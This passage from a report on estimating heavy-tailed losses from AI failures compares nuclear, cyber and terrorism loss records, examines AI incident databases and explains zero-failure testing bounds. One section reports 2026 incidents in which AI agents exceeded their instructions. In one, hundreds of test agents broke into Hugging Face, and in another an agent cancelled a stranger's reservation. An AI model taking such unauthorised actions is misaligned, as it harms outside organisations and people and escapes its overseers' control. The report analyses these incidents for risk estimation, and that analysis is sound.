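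The radiation result is also fragile. In Wheatley and Sornette (2015), *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, the same comparison gives a p-value of 0.01 with the top 15 accidents and 0.06 with the top 20. Wheatley and Sornette also ran their outlier tests on simulated samples of 30 values that contained no outliers but came from a somewhat heavier-tailed curve than the tests assumed. The tests raised false alarms 30% to 50% of the time, instead of the 10% they should have, and about half of the samples gave no sign that the assumed curve was wrong.

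Three Mile Island's place among the four accidents is also in some doubt. Sornette and colleagues left it out of their own count of large releases because they judged that little radioactive gas and iodine had escaped. Without it, the cluster would have three members.

If dragon kings exist, the mathematics of extremes is no longer a safe guide, because its theorems assume that one process produces events of all sizes. However, the separate mechanism behind them might give some warning. Wheatley and Sornette found a possible example in US stock-index futures, where the largest outlier was the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. In their account, dragon kings occur in markets when trades respond almost entirely to earlier trades rather than to news.

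For costs, Wheatley and colleagues kept the Pareto law but also tried a version with an alpha of 0.4 above 1.1 billion dollars, estimated from five accidents. At their highest accident rate, this version raised the chance of a year at least as costly as 2011 from 0.8% to 1.3%. At 1.3% a year, there would be an even chance of another loss on Fukushima's scale within about 50 years, though they warn of "tremendous estimation uncertainty".

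### Engineers' estimates against the record

Engineers usually estimate nuclear risk from the bottom up, using probabilistic safety assessment. They list events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and work out which safety systems would have to fail before the reactor core was damaged. They then combine the probabilities of those failures. According to Sornette and colleagues, the estimates from such assessments are typically one case of core damage every 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years, with a large early release of radiation about a tenth as often.

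By 2012 the world's reactors had run for 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years and had three to five core-damage events, depending on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count as one event or three. Even the most pessimistic of the typical estimates implies only about one. The excess could be due to chance, since an expected number between 1 and 1.5 would still give an 8% to 19% probability of three or more events.

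The record of large releases is harder to reconcile with the estimates, which imply 0.10 to 0.15 of them over the same period. There were two, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the estimates were right, the chance of two or more would have been about 1% at most. Sornette and colleagues caution against broad conclusions from such small numbers, so they also compared the whole range of losses. The engineers' thin-tailed curve missed the heavy tail of the real losses, and it put the frequency of accidents costing more than 1 billion dollars about 100 times too low.

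Insurers made an early estimate of one serious accident per 400 reactor-years, while a government study estimated one per 20,000. Over 12,500 reactor-years, these rates imply about 31 accidents and 0.6 accidents. If "serious" means core damage, the insurers' estimate was roughly as far above the record as the government study's was below it. If it means a loss above 20 million dollars, the insurers were about right, since Wheatley and colleagues put the recent rate at one per 330 to 500 reactor-years. A forecast of serious failures is therefore of little use unless the forecaster defines "serious".

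Wheatley and colleagues report a reply from specialists in safety assessment, who say that the method is sound but that its users often restrict it to normal operation or to accidents that begin inside the plant. The specialists argue that a study with those limits does not estimate total risk, so comparing it with all accidents worldwide is unfair. Sornette and colleagues similarly note that typical assessments treat each reactor as a single unit in an ideal environment, which leaves out earthquakes or floods that hit several reactors at once, as happened at Fukushima.

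This defends the method, but it does not make the numbers more useful for estimating total risk, which is how politicians and insurers sometimes use them. If an assessment leaves out floods, readers have to add the flood risk from another source, and they cannot tell from the reported figure how much to add.

Some nuclear experts also object to the historical approach. They argue that every reactor is different and that the industry changes its designs and procedures after each accident, so there is no fixed population from which to calculate a rate. Three Mile Island led to full-scale control-room simulators at individual plants, and Fukushima has pushed designers towards reactors that can shed heat for long periods without mains power. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insured people and firms also learn from accidents, yet actuaries still find stable patterns in their losses. The nuclear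 record partly supports both sides. Accident frequency changed a great deal as the industry learned, so old rates would have been misleading, but the heavy tail has persisted since 1980.

### Losses from cyber incidents

Cyber incidents resemble AI failures more closely, because software faults can spread quickly and many organisations depend on the same systems. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) covers 956 events between 2000 and 2008 in which organisations, mostly in the United States, lost personal records. Above about 70,000 records per event, the sizes followed a Pareto law with an alpha of 0.7 ± 0.1. The largest event exposed more than 90 million records.

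The number of events grew explosively until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the distribution of their sizes hardly changed. This distribution was also similar across businesses, universities, government agencies and medical services. With an alpha of 0.7, doubling the observation period multiplies the typical total of lost records by about 2.7, even if events occur at a constant rate.

Maillart and Sornette found that the largest losses of records grew with the number of employees raised to the power 1.3, so an organisation with ten times the staff could expect its worst losses to be about 20 times as large. They inferred that once somebody had broken in, taking many records was not much harder than taking a few.

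*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) cites a regression in which the cost of a breach is proportional to the number of records raised to the power 0.76, so a breach of ten times as many records costs less than six times as much. If that held for the largest breaches, an alpha of 0.7 for records would become 0.7/0.76, or about 0.92, for money. The tail would be lighter, but the mean would still be infinite. The regression covers only breaches of up to about 100,000 records, so applying it to breaches of millions is a guess.

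*The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) uses a commercial database that records losses in dollars. The median loss was 108,000 dollars and the mean was 16.8 million, around 160 times as large. More than 90% of losses were below the mean. The largest 0.5%, about 23 losses, added up to roughly as much as all the others combined.

These figures come from the 4,667 events with a known loss, only 3.5% of the 132,126 in the database. Large losses are probably overrepresented among them, because companies are reluctant to disclose incidents and a large loss is more likely to end up in court or in the news. If the other events had cost nothing, the mean over the whole database would be about 600,000 dollars instead of 16.8 million.

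*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) applied the Hill estimator to the same database and found typical values of alpha below 0.5 for most kinds of incident. These estimates may be too low, because they were calculated at many different thresholds, and Wheatley and Sornette warn that a threshold set too low makes a tail look heavier than it is. Still, alpha would have to be more than twice these estimates for the mean to be finite.

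Most of these incidents involve attackers, who choose their targets, but the database also has categories for accidents. Shevchenko and colleagues list 44 losses from processing errors, such as a software bug that mishandles orders, with a median of 660,000 dollars and a mean of 76.6 million. For 63 errors in configuring or installing IT systems, the median was 800,000 dollars and the mean 17.1 million. The means are far above the medians, so extreme losses evidently can occur without an attacker. But the means are very uncertain. With only 44 processing errors, the standard error of their mean is about 40 million dollars.

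Data breaches have a natural maximum size, since nobody can lose more records than the largest database holds. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette cite evidence that this limit already measurably affects the size of the largest breaches. Later work has found that a log-normal curve fits breach sizes as well as a Pareto law with such a cap. The cap depends on how much data organisations keep in one place, so it rises as they move their records into large cloud services.

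In the second quarter of 2018, Wheatley and colleagues forecast how many records hackers would take in the United States in the second half of that year. Their median was 0.5 billion, with a 5% chance of more than 7 billion, enough to double the total of all previous years. The outcome was close to the median. This supports the forecast, but it is almost no evidence about whether the 7 billion figure was right, because a forecast with a far lighter or heavier tail could have had the same median.

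### How far rival curves disagree

Clauset and Woodard also fitted a third curve, the stretched exponential, and the data could not rule it out either. Across the curves, the estimated chance of at least one attack between 1968 and 2007 as deadly as that of 11 September 2001 ranged from 11% to 35%.

The range held when Clauset and Woodard allowed for the type of weapon, the economic development of the country attacked, and whether the attack was domestic or international, and when they used only data up to 1998. They concluded that the September 11 attack was not a statistical outlier, even though it was so much larger than any other. This is the opposite of the dragon-king argument. A wide gap between the largest event and the next is not enough to prove a separate mechanism, because such gaps are normal under a heavy-tailed law.

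Clauset and Woodard also tested their method on simulated data for which they knew the true probability. With 100 or more events, the average estimate was within a few per cent of it. The simulated data followed a power law, so the test shows that the method works with a limited amount of data, but not how wrong the estimate would be if the true curve were of another kind.

The nuclear record has the same ambiguity. When Wheatley and colleagues fitted curves to the whole period instead of only the years after 1980, a log-normal fit almost exactly as well as two Pareto laws joined at $800 million. Their fitted values imply that an accident above $20 million has a 0.16% chance of costing as much as Fukushima under the log-normal and a 0.22% chance under the joined Pareto laws. The chance of a loss ten times that of Fukushima is about one in 13,000 under the log-normal and one in 3,300 under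 the joined Pareto laws.

The choice of period matters even more here. The Pareto law fitted to accidents after 1980 gives a 0.7% chance of an accident the size of Fukushima, three to four times the figures for the whole record. The fitted curves can't settle whether the industry changed after Three Mile Island, so analysts should use the higher figure if they think it did and the whole record otherwise.

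### Choosing a reference class for AI

A reference class is the group of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. The choice of class can easily affect a forecast of AI losses more than all the later steps. Suppose an insurer wants to price insurance for an AI agent that processes refunds. If the insurer classes the agent's mistakes as IT processing errors, the commercial database gives a mean loss of 76.6 million dollars. If the typical mistake is to reveal a customer's details, the category of unintentional disclosure seems to fit, and its mean loss is 1.3 million dollars. The first figure is 57 times the second for the same agent.

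A narrower class is more relevant but has fewer cases. The database's 44 processing errors are closer to what the refund agent does than its 4,667 losses of every kind, but 44 losses are too few to estimate a tail exponent precisely. Malavasi and colleagues faced this choice when they compared one model for all kinds of cyber loss with a separate model for each, and their test could not show which was better.

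The table shows what several published values of alpha imply for large losses. The epidemic figure comes from Wheatley and Sornette, who fitted 168 outbreaks since 1960 that each killed more than 300 people. Clauset and Woodard report an exponent of 2.4 for terrorist attacks, which corresponds to an alpha of 1.4 because their exponent is always one higher than alpha.

| Reference class | What counts as size | alpha | Chance of exceeding 100 times the threshold | Chance of exceeding 1,000 times the threshold |
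|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nuclear accidents after 1980 | dollars | 0.55 | 7.9% | 2.2% |
| Losses of personal records | records | 0.7 | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Epidemics since 1960 | deaths | 1.05 | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Terrorist attacks | deaths | 1.4 | 0.16% | 0.006% |

The values in the last column vary by a factor of about 350, and none of these classes is obviously the right one for AI. They also measure different kinds of harm, and the distribution of deaths may have a different tail from the distribution of dollar losses.

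A sensible way to choose a technology for comparison is to ask what makes a small failure grow into a large one. In a nuclear accident, damage grows as physical barriers fail and depends heavily on what is nearby. Wheatley and Sornette point out that Fukushima cost sixty times as much as Three Mile Island despite a smaller release of radiation. The damage from a bad AI refund rule grows as the rule is applied to more customers before anyone notices, which is more like an epidemic or a faulty software update. A failure by an agent with access to a company's whole customer database resembles a data breach, because reaching a million records may be no harder than reaching one.

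It is reasonable to treat most nuclear accidents as independent, because a reactor failure in one country does not usually make reactors elsewhere fail. AI losses can be correlated, so a curve fitted to nuclear losses could describe the harm from AI at one company fairly well but badly underestimate the total across companies.

Accident rates from other technologies are harder to apply to AI than the shape of the tail of their severity distributions. The rate of nuclear accidents fell several-fold after 1970, and the rate of identity losses from data breaches rose explosively up to 2006, so an early estimate of either rate would soon have been useless. The distribution of breach sizes, however, was stable throughout. The cyber databases also lack a count of the systems that could have failed, whereas the nuclear data include the number of reactors. A company can count its own AI system's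 failures to estimate frequency and use other industries' records only for severity.

### Lookalike distributions

In 2025 researchers proposed the "lookalike distribution", a way to borrow a loss curve without trusting it completely. The forecaster takes the curve of a similar process that has plenty of data and mixes in a small part with a heavy tail, to allow for failures that the similar process never has. If w is the weight of the heavy part, then

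P(X > x) = (1 − w) × P_similar(X > x) + w × P_heavy(X > x)

Suppose a company replaces its refund clerks with an AI agent. It has good records of the clerks' costly mistakes, which follow a Pareto law that starts at 10,000 dollars with an alpha of 2. The company assumes that 98% of the agent's costly mistakes will be like the clerks'. For the other 2%, it uses a Pareto law that also starts at 10,000 dollars but has the alpha of 0.7 from identity losses. All of these numbers are invented except the 0.7.

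| Chance that one costly mistake exceeds | Clerks' curve alone | Mixture | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 dollars | 1% | 1.4% | 1.4 |
| 1 million dollars | 0.01% | 0.09% | 9 |
| 10 million dollars | 0.0001% | 0.016% | 160 |
| 1 billion dollars | 0.00000001% | 0.0006% | 63,000 |

The median mistake is about 14,000 dollars on both curves. The 2% accounts for nearly all of the probability of a loss above 1 million dollars. The clerks' curve has a mean of 20,000 dollars, but the mixture's mean is infinite, and would be even if the heavy part had a weight of 0.01%. If losses cannot exceed 1 billion dollars, the mixture's mean is about 40,000 dollars, so the heavy part doubles the expected cost of a mistake.

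An error in the weight, like an error in frequency, matters much less than an error in alpha. Halving the weight from 2% to 1% halves the chance of a billion-dollar loss, while raising the heavy part's alpha from 0.7 to 1.1 divides that chance by about 100.

Early experience will not settle either number. The clerks' curve predicts one loss above 100,000 dollars in the agent's first 100 costly mistakes, and the mixture predicts 1.4. In the first 1,000 costly mistakes, the mixture predicts only about 0.9 losses above 1 million dollars, which leaves roughly a 40% chance of seeing none. The company can check the borrowed curve within months, but for years the heavy part of the mixture will remain an assumption based on another industry's accidents.

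## What the record of AI incidents shows

A company that borrows part of its loss curve from another industry would want to replace that part with data on AI's own losses as soon as it could. Public databases already hold more than a thousand AI incidents, but they are much better for counting incidents than for measuring their size, and many of the incidents are crimes rather than mistakes.

### How the databases collect and score incidents

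The best-known source is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. Anyone can submit a case, and much of the material comes from news stories. The AI Incident Tracker, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses a language model to sort these cases by cause, kind of risk and severity. According to MIT, the model's classifications match the consensus of experts about as closely as two experts' classifications match each other. The model still makes errors, so MIT advises readers to treat patterns in the data as indicative rather than conclusive.

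MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* defines a severity scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The scale builds on one from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and adds measurable criteria. Each incident gets a separate score for every kind of harm, such as physical injury or financial loss. MIT's charts count incidents by their highest score in any category, and readers can filter for levels 4 (severe) and 5. These counts can change without any new incident because MIT keeps revising its classifier.

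*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses the tracker's data as of 10 June 2026, when the tracker covered 1,498 incidents.

| Kind of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
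| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |

The number of recorded AI incidents depends heavily on how researchers collect cases. *RiskNet* (2026) describes an automated news search that grouped 264,700 reports into 54,386 incidents, about 36 times as many as in MIT's tracker. Neither total is a good estimate of how often AI fails.

### Accidents, deepfakes and fraud

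About half of the incidents in MIT's tracker are intentional. Most cases in the largest category, malicious actors, involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. MIT also finds that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. The number of accidents could still have risen. If accidents went from 100 out of 200 incidents to 150 out of 450, their share would fall from a half to a third.

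The 314 system failures do not include every AI mistake. A chatbot that gives false information may instead count as misinformation, and an agent that reveals customer records may count as a privacy incident.

Choosing only the worst incidents does not separate accidents from crimes either. Reuters' *Growing AI liability risks outpace policyholders ability to address them* (2025) mentions two of the more severe cases in the tracker. In one, an industrial robot killed a worker it had mistaken for an object. In the other, criminals used a deepfake, a realistic fake video or voice, to trick an executive into transferring millions. A forecaster studying mistakes would count only the first, although both could have the same severity score.

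For the think tank RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026), Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson examined 713 public incidents and 249 lawsuits involving generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports that 599 of the incidents (84%) involved misinformation or deepfakes. Of the lawsuits, 150 (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models.

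Only 13% of the incidents in MIT's tracker fall under misinformation. RAND's share differs partly because it covers only generative AI and includes deepfakes, many of which MIT probably classes under malicious actors. Someone who took a base rate from either source without checking the definitions could be off by a factor of six.

The figures of 713 and 249 are counts of cases, so a lawsuit over a few hundred dollars adds as much to the total as one over a billion. They also cover few of the firms that a forecaster of AI mistakes would care about most. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, notes that businesses that use AI rather than develop it hardly appear in the data yet.

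### Incidents per unit of use

AI use is rising, so a rising number of incidents does not show that AI is becoming less safe. Trout and colleagues wanted an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. No public data give such a rate, so they built an index of incidents and an index of usage, both set to 1 in 2023, and compared how fast each grew.

The incident index is the average of four series. One counts generative-AI cases in the AI Incident Database, and another counts lawsuits over similar systems. The other two combine figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about their own services, such as the number of accounts banned or the amount of content reported to child-protection authorities. The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on access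 to models. Business spending counts double because the other series mostly reflect consumers.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by 80%, or roughly 56% a year.

Trout and colleagues then recalculated the ratio, leaving out each series and then each pair of series in turn. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. In the exception, the incident index contained only the two companies' disclosures, which have little data for 2023. When they left out just one series, the ratio in 2025 was between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level.

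This check shows that the result does not depend on any one series, but it cannot detect an error that affects the whole record. Companies have good reason not to disclose failures in their own operations, and Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting is growing as AI becomes routine. If the public record included one failure in ten in 2023 and one in fifty in 2025, the true failure rate would not have fallen.

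The only comparison within a single company comes from OpenAI, whose count of moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025. Daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the count per message fell by only about 12%. Better detection may explain part of the count's growth, since a company that looks harder for misuse will find more of it. These actions mostly concern what users tried to do with the system, so they are weak evidence about the system's own mistakes.

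Trout and colleagues call their conclusion directional because three yearly figures are too few to establish a trend. They also warn that the ratio does not describe the distribution of losses.

### The largest claims

The evidence that the worst failures are becoming more expensive is a handful of examples, including Air Canada's refund and the defamation suit against Google. Trout and colleagues add lawsuits over deaths allegedly linked to chatbots, which they think could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. They do not measure the largest loss each year in a consistent way, so the examples suggest that it is rising but don't establish it.

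The claimant in the Google case is Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota. According to the newsletter article *The coverage gap*, Google's AI Overviews, which place generated summaries in search results, invented a lawsuit by a state attorney general against the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts after seeing this, costing it $25 million in sales in 2024, and is asking for more than $110 million.

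Neither sum is an established loss. Lost sales overstate lost profit, because the company avoided the cost of doing the work. If, for illustration, its profit margin were 20%, 25 million dollars in lost sales would mean 5 million in lost profit. The court could also award damages for harm to the company's reputation, or award nothing.

Some larger sums are real but did not result from mistakes by deployed AI systems. Mondaq's *AI Litigation Roundup* describes Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which covers about 500,000 works at roughly $3,000 each. The central issue was Anthropic's downloading and keeping of pirated books. The engineering firm Arup lost £20 million when criminals used deepfakes of its staff on a video call. If a small data set of AI mistakes wrongly included either sum, that sum could dominate it.

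Insurers' figures have a similar problem. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) covers a report from the insurer Allianz Commercial, which is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros. Some concern vehicle accidents in which an AI safety system was allegedly defective, and others come from shareholders who say executives misled them about AI. Allianz thinks such cases could easily cost the insurance industry around 100 million dollars in total. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* cites specialist AI insurers who put the potential liabilities of the biggest AI companies in the tens or even hundreds of billions. The second estimate is at least 100 times the first, mainly because it includes claims that nobody has yet won or even filed. The specialists also have an interest in selling cover.

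### Agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their AI agents had taken unauthorised actions. The effects varied greatly in size. National Law Review's *Rogue AI* mentions agents that compromised other organisations' infrastructure and one that cancelled a stranger's reservation to move its user up a waiting list.

In the most prominent case, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical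 Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency reports that the tests dated back to April and that harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Months could therefore pass between a failure and its disclosure, which matters when losses grow the longer a failure goes unnoticed.

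The Hugging Face breach shows how much a forecast depends on what is counted as one failure. The breach can be counted as 700 modest failures, one per agent, or as a single failure with a very wide reach. The second method is better here because the agents were communicating, so their failures were not independent. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of joining an attack, one or two would be expected to join, and 700 would be practically impossible. A forecaster who multiplied one agent's failure rate by the number of agents would have missed this kind of event.

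None of these numbers measures financial loss. To place the breach on a severity curve, an analyst would need to know what Hugging Face spent on investigation and repairs, what its users lost, and what the response cost OpenAI. The number of organisations is a poor substitute, because a breach of one widely used platform can do more harm than breaches of three small firms. The incidents also happened during developers' tests, so dividing their number by the number of tasks customers give to agents would not produce a meaningful frequency.

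### How reporting distorts the record

Journalists tend to report failures that are large or strange, so a database that relies on news will miss many small ones. Failures will then look rarer and, on average, more severe than they are, and the tail will look heavier. Suppose a loss ten times as large is twice as likely to reach the news. Large losses will thin out more slowly in the database than in reality, and the measured alpha will be too low by the base-10 logarithm of 2, or about 0.3. A true alpha of 1.2 would appear as 0.9, so a forecaster would wrongly conclude that the mean was infinite. The error disappears above the size at which every loss makes the news, but few cases are that large.

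The press also reports more incidents when interest in AI grows, even if the number of failures stays the same, which makes the trend look too steep. When failures become routine, coverage can shrink, which makes the trend look too flat.

Most incident reports give no monetary figure for the harm. If the incidents with a known cost are mainly those that reached court, the average will be too high, as it probably is in the commercial cyber database. Confidential settlements can make the average too low, because some of the largest losses may be missing from the record. Counting claims as losses usually overstates severity. Waiting for final judgments understates losses in recent years, since even a small case like Moffatt's can take more than a year.

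Some AI losses are also missing from the record because insurers classify them under other types of insurance. Allianz warns that a loss involving AI may be recorded under cyber, product liability or crime insurance, IT-Online reports. This lowers the estimated frequency of AI losses, and it can hide large losses as easily as small ones.

Near misses rarely enter the record. If an agent prepares a payment to the wrong account and an employee stops it, there is no loss to report. Counting only losses therefore underestimates how often the agent fails, which matters most if the company later stops having employees check payments. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a federal database of AI incidents modelled on aviation's reporting system, to which pilots can report their own errors in confidence. Such a database could show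 how often failures nearly cause harm, but someone would still have to estimate how large the harm would have been.

AI systems can change within months, and many incident records concern chatbots and image generators that could not spend money or alter other systems. Estimates for agents based on these records will probably be too low for severity. They may also be too high for frequency if newer models make fewer mistakes. The two errors could partly cancel in an estimate of the average loss, but not in an estimate of the worst loss, which depends mostly on severity.

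### Forecasts of more incidents

In 2025 a team trained statistical models on the AI Incident Database and predicted that incidents could rise 6- to 11-fold within five years, or 43% to 62% a year. IT-Online, citing MIT, reports 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. That is growth of 72% and then 48%, so the forecast looks plausible so far.

The forecast covers the number of incidents the database will receive, including misuse, but not their size. Its implications for the largest loss depend on alpha. If the severity curve stays the same and losses are independent, a 6- to 11-fold rise in the number of losses makes the typical largest one about 3 to 5 times as large at alpha 1.5, and about 13 to 31 times as large at alpha 0.7.

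Both calculations assume the new incidents resemble the old ones. The largest accidental loss may hardly change if most of the growth comes from deepfakes, but it could grow much faster than the count suggests if most comes from agents with access to bank accounts or company databases.

### Whether the record can yield a tail exponent

No one appears to have published an estimate of alpha for the money lost through AI mistakes. *RiskNet* reports a power law with an exponent of about 2.53 for the number of news reports about each incident. That number measures attention, and a harmless but funny chatbot error can easily get more coverage than an expensive one.

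Giudici and colleagues come closer to measuring harm. They apply versions of the Gini index, which is 0 when all values are equal and approaches 1 when a few values make up nearly all of the total, to MIT's severity scores. They find that environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms are the most concentrated. But the scores stop at 5, so they cannot show whether the worst incident did ten times or ten thousand times as much harm as the next worst.

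The numbers of incidents at levels 4 and 5 could give a rough estimate of alpha if each level began at a known dollar loss. Suppose 40 incidents reach level 4, and 4 of those also reach level 5. Alpha is 1 if level 5 begins at ten times the loss of level 4, and 0.5 if it begins at a hundred times. Chance also matters a lot, since the first estimate would fall from 1 to 0.7 if 8 incidents rather than 4 reached level 5. The levels would also have to include only accidental losses, measured in money, but MIT's overall severity rating doesn't work that way.

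Adding up the few known claims does not work either. The earlier Hill estimator example used invented losses of 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 4 million dollars, with a threshold of 1 million. The table adds Wolf River's loss to these as a fifth.

| Value used for Wolf River's loss | Estimated alpha |
|---|---:|
| 110 million dollars, the amount it is seeking | 0.68 |
| 25 million dollars, its alleged lost sales | 0.85 |
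| 5 million dollars, lost profit at an invented 20% margin | 1.17 |
| Nothing, if the claim has no merit | 1.50 |

Whether the estimated mean is finite therefore depends on one unresolved lawsuit. Standard errors help little here because they measure random variation, not uncertainty about the size of the largest loss.

Research on cyber risk has far more data but faces the same shortage. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) explains that the literature contains too few large cyber catastrophes to test whether their losses follow a power law, so it adds many smaller events, the "kittens", and assumes that both sizes come from one distribution. Doing the same for AI would mean fitting one curve to both Moffatt's refund and a fault in a model used by thousands of companies. If the second kind of failure has its own mechanism, as dragon kings would, small losses can't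 be used to estimate how large it can be. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses cyber records more cautiously, to check which kinds of loss occur but not to estimate how often AI agents would cause them.

Better reporting would help, but slowly. If half of the 453 incidents in 2025 were accidents and 5% of those had a verified loss above $1 million, there would be about 11 tail events a year. At that rate, collecting the 50 events used in the earlier example would take more than four years, and collecting the 450 needed to tell an alpha of 1.1 from an alpha of 1 would take about 40 years. Many of the systems in the data would be obsolete long before then.

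## What a test without failures can prove

A company cannot wait forty years for enough public data to accumulate, but it can test its own system before release. The best possible result is a test with no failures. This puts an upper limit on how often the system fails, though the limit is higher than most people would guess. It doesn't show how severe a failure would be, because there are no failures to measure.

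### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that one trial goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n trials all go well is (1 − p)^n. The zero-failure bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

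p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 1,000 failures. To show that the rate is below one in a billion, a company would need about 3 billion trials without a failure, which would take 95 years at one trial a second. A thousand copies running side by side could finish in five weeks, but someone would still have to find a way to check 3 billion answers.

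The 3 in the formula comes from using 95% confidence, and at 99% confidence it becomes 4.6. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the 95% bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

A 95% confidence level means that a system with p at 0.1% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that p is below 0.1%. The difference matters if a company tests one version after another and releases the first that passes. If 20 versions all had a true failure rate of 0.1%, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them would complete its 3,000 trials without a failure.

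### Why testing alone falls short

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI companies did. Airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, although the official figure excludes software faults. Such a strict limit is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examined whether anyone could show that software was this reliable.

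If failures occur at a constant average rate and the observer starts with no opinion about that rate, software that has run for t0 hours without a failure has a t0/(t0 + t) chance of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure.

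Fixing faults during testing improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In figures Littlewood and Strigini give for a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Engineers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures early, which leaves the faults that rarely cause one. In data on some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

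Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, write that the limit this argument sets depends on how much testing is practical, and that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. They reject other writers' use of the argument as proof of a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They add that in very long tests, doubts about the test equipment and the program that judges whether each result is correct become more important than the number of trials.

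### Evidence from before the test

A Bayesian statistician would argue that nobody starts from complete ignorance. Bayesian methods combine a prior belief with the test results, so good prior evidence can reduce the number of trials needed. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the prior evidence counts as b extra hours of operation without failure. After t0 hours of testing without failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is (b + t0)/(b + t0 + t).

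Suppose a company wants to show that its system has an even chance of running for a million hours without a failure, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. Then b, which represents the company's belief before the test, has to be 999,000. Nearly all of the support for the claim has to come from that prior belief, because the test contributes only 0.1 per cent of the million hours.

Such a strong prior is hard to justify. Even if a development method has produced ten sufficiently reliable products out of ten, an observer who began with no opinion should still give the eleventh a 1 in 12 chance of not being reliable enough. That calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no convincing measure of similarity between software products. The assumption looks even weaker for a new AI model that can do things its predecessor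 could not.

Having a second system check the first helps less than one might hope. If two models each miss one dangerous request in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in a million. But in experiments where separate teams wrote programs for the same task, combining the programs helped much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are difficult for every program. If the same requests confuse both models, the pair may miss nearly one in 1,000.

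Conservative Bayesian inference needs less from the prior. The company states one belief that it can defend, such as 90% confidence that the system has no fault of the relevant kind, and makes the most pessimistic assumption about everything else. Here that means assuming that a faulty system has a failure rate just above the limit L that the company wants to rule out, because among the rates above L, this one is the most likely to produce a clean test. If c is the prior confidence, the confidence after n clean trials is at least

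c / [c + (1 − c) × (1 − L)^n]

With L at 0.1%, a company that starts at 90% reaches 95% after about 750 clean trials instead of 3,000. This 95% is a degree of belief about p, unlike the 95% in the rule of three. A company that starts at 50% needs about 2,900 trials, so a weak prior barely reduces the testing needed. For a limit of one in a billion, even a company that starts at 90% needs about 750 million trials.

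Littlewood and Strigini argue that good engineering practice is evidence that a program is free of faults, not that it has any particular failure rate above zero. It can be reasonable to believe that the few lines of code that enforce a payment limit are free of faults. That belief is much harder to defend for a language model, which chooses its words partly at random and may still have a tiny probability of giving a harmful answer after careful training.

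### Driverless miles

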